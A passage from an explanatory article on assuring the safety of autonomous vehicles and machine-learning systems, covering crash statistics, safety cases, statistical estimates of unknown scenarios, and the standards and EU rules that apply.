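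An average could hide even failures that did cause crashes. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through an unusual situation where Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely to injure someone as a human driver is on an average mile. This would add only 0.004 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. An average also cannot include an event that has not yet happened, such as an earthquake that strands hundreds of cars at once.

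The crash record is therefore strong evidence that the cars prevent injuries on ordinary city streets, but weak evidence about their safety around closed freeway lanes. Waymo cites RAND Corporation research concluding that deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. This supports running the service, but not necessarily in every situation, because a company can keep the cars off freeways and still prevent most of the injuries on city streets. The people who benefit may also not be those at risk, since fewer crashes at junctions don't protect a crew working in a closed lane.

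### The safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so developers increasingly combine several kinds in a safety case, a structured document that states a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the claim follows from the evidence. Before releasing a new version of its system, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether the version is free of unreasonable risk. After release, it checks that judgement against the crash record.

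In a small part of such a case, the developer might claim that the car does not endanger workers in closed lanes. The argument could be that the car avoids every lane it recognises as closed, and slows down early enough to stop whenever it is unsure. The evidence could include tests of the detector on many kinds of closure, fault-injection tests in which the detector misses the cones, and road data collected since the last update. This structure helps a critic find the weak point. For example, a critic could point out that the car will not slow down if it is confident that a closed lane is open.

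A long document can also make weak evidence look strong. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They consider a company whose development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. Without other knowledge, the probability that the next project also succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the new product has a 92% chance of meeting its target, and so a one in 12 chance of missing it. A good history and a long test without failures are better together than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that they still fall far short of what the strictest targets require.

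### What standards and laws require

Current rules mostly require developers to search for unexpected situations and justify their response. They seldom set a numerical limit on failures.

| Rule | Scope | Requirement for unexpected situations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Search for unknown dangerous scenarios and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
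| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Make a safety case and check its assumptions during use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Derive safety requirements for the AI and its data, and argue that it meets them |
| European aviation guidance (2024) | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Define the operational design domain and monitor whether the system stays inside it |
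| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Make the system resilient to errors, faults and attacks |

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. Developers make known dangerous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones, which then become known. Nobody can count the unknown scenarios directly, but statisticians have a way to estimate how often they will appear. If a fleet records N surprises and n₁ of them are of a kind seen only once, the probability that the next surprise is of a new kind is about

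n₁ / N.

If a fleet has recorded 5,000 surprises, and 50 of them were of a kind seen only once, about one in 100 future surprises would be of a new kind. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it becomes unreliable when the fleet moves to another city. It also doesn't measure how dangerous a new surprise will be.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for a vehicle's crash rate. It emphasizes checking assumptions during use, which addresses the problem of updates. For example, if a car enters a closed lane after an update meant to prevent this, the developer can restrict the fleet without waiting for a crash. UL 4600 and the two ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard.

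The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its guidance as a concept paper and followed it with a formal regulatory proposal in November 2025. Under the guidance, a model should stop learning before it enters service, which makes earlier tests more relevant to its later behaviour. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, is stricter and does not recommend machine learning at any safety level.

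Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and requires protection against attacks such as manipulated inputs. Developers must state their system's accuracy, but the article sets no minimum. It mostly doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because they have their own EU approval laws. The Commission must include the Act's requirements when it writes new rules under those laws.

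An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and operating critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.
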